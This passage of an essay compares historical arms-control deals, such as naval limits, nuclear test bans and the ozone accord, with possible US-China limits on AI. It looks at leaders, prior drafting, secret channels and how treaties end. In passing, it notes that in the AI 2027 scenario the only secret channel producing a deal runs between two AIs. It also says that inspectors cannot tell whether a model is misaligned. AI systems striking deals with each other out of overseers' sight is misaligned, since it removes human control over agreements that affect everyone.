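Survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) support the idea that hawkish leaders have an advantage over doves at home when starting a reconciliation. But *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks 2022) argues that people abroad may respond less favorably to a hawk's friendly gestures than to a dove's, which could cancel out the advantage.

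This research mostly concerns elected leaders. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that in autocracies doves are better placed to reach a deal, because they want one and have no voters to convince. Powerful officials may be able to remove an autocrat, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, so a hawkish reputation does little to persuade them. The best pairing would be an elected hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Goldfien studies only these two pairs, both of which succeeded, so the theory needs testing on pairs that failed.

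Trump has some of the hawk's advantage with American voters. Xi has called for more cooperation on AI than Trump has, but this does not show that he is a dove, because a government that is behind in AI has good reason to call for cooperation.

### What was in place when the trigger came

Several of the successful negotiations involved a leader who was new or had recently become more secure. Harding had been president for eight months when the naval conference opened, and Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for just over a year when Chernobyl exploded. Khrushchev became premier four days before he announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1958. The 1963 test ban and the 2026 talks are exceptions. About half of the Cold War fell within two years of a new leader taking over in Washington or Moscow, so finding one near a treaty proves little by itself. Vaynman's statistics are more persuasive because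 they include years without an agreement.

In most cases, someone had also done much of the drafting before the crisis. There were written proposals for a limited test ban and a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis, guidelines on nuclear accidents before Chernobyl, and a framework agreement on ozone before scientists reported the ozone hole. In 1921, however, Charles Evans Hughes had no shared draft and surprised the other delegations with his proposal. For AI, there are private proposals, such as MIRI's draft treaty, but no text that American and Chinese officials have spent years debating. The scenarios seldom show anyone drafting such a text before the crisis.

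Private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev helped the two sides negotiate, as did scientists from both blocs, who worked out in 1958 how to detect nuclear tests. In AI 2027, by contrast, the only secret channel that produces a deal is between two AIs. Privacy also helps a government that wants to lie, as Gorbachev's did about germ weapons. Expert contacts may have limits too. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding found that more complex nuclear safety technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An American laboratory might have the same difficulty explaining to Chinese engineers how it keeps a model under control.

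The limits were mostly narrow, which made them easier to check but left other routes open. Navies built large cruisers, and governments moved nuclear tests underground and put more warheads on their missiles. The 1987 treaty was broader because it banned a whole class of missiles. This also helped inspectors, since any such missile they found after the deadline was a violation. AI 2027 goes much further and has both countries replace their AI chips. AI 2040 is closer to the historical pattern in its first year, when the main rules concern datacentres and a pause in training.

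Scenario treaties also tend to differ from past ones in how they are meant to end. Many proposed AI pauses would end once researchers can build superintelligence safely. Finke examined eight treaties, including those on battleships, missile defence and ozone, and found that they mainly explain how one country may leave, and that none sets out the conditions for ending the whole agreement. The drafters of an AI pause would therefore have to write those conditions without a precedent.

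### How much the cases can prove

The eight historical cases are a very small sample, and they are not independent. Six come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Gorbachev was in power for part or all of four, so one unusual leader may account for much of the pattern.

Rival powers also had more than one motive for negotiating. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for a stable nuclear balance alone cannot explain the Cold War negotiations, because both superpowers also used them to contain challenges to their joint dominance. China's approaching bomb gave them this second reason to negotiate in 1963. If Washington and Beijing ever limit AI, one motive may be to keep dangerous models away from everyone else. Observers could easily miss this and attribute the limits entirely to whatever accident came just before.

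Successful agreements are easier to remember than failed ones, and their histories tend to become simpler. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, calls the Cuban crisis "the first impetus to pursue true nuclear arms control". By the time of the crisis, the two governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests for four years. Attempts that failed before reaching a conference are even harder to find, so the last column of the table leaves many out.

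Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear history applies to AI. Fujimoto and Benz rely on it because the dangers are comparable in scale, it is the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know its ideas. That familiarity makes nuclear history convenient to discuss but doesn't make it a better guide. They accept the usual objections that AI is digital, fast-moving and largely in private hands. They conclude that it may be too early for limits on military AI and recommend confidence-building measures for now.

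The speed of AI seems to me the most serious of these objections. Private ownership is less new, since companies also made CFCs and governments still agreed to phase them out. How much it matters that AI is digital depends on what a treaty limits. Chips and datacentres are physical, but inspectors have no accepted way to tell whether a model is misaligned, and a treaty that depended on knowing this would have no close nuclear precedent.
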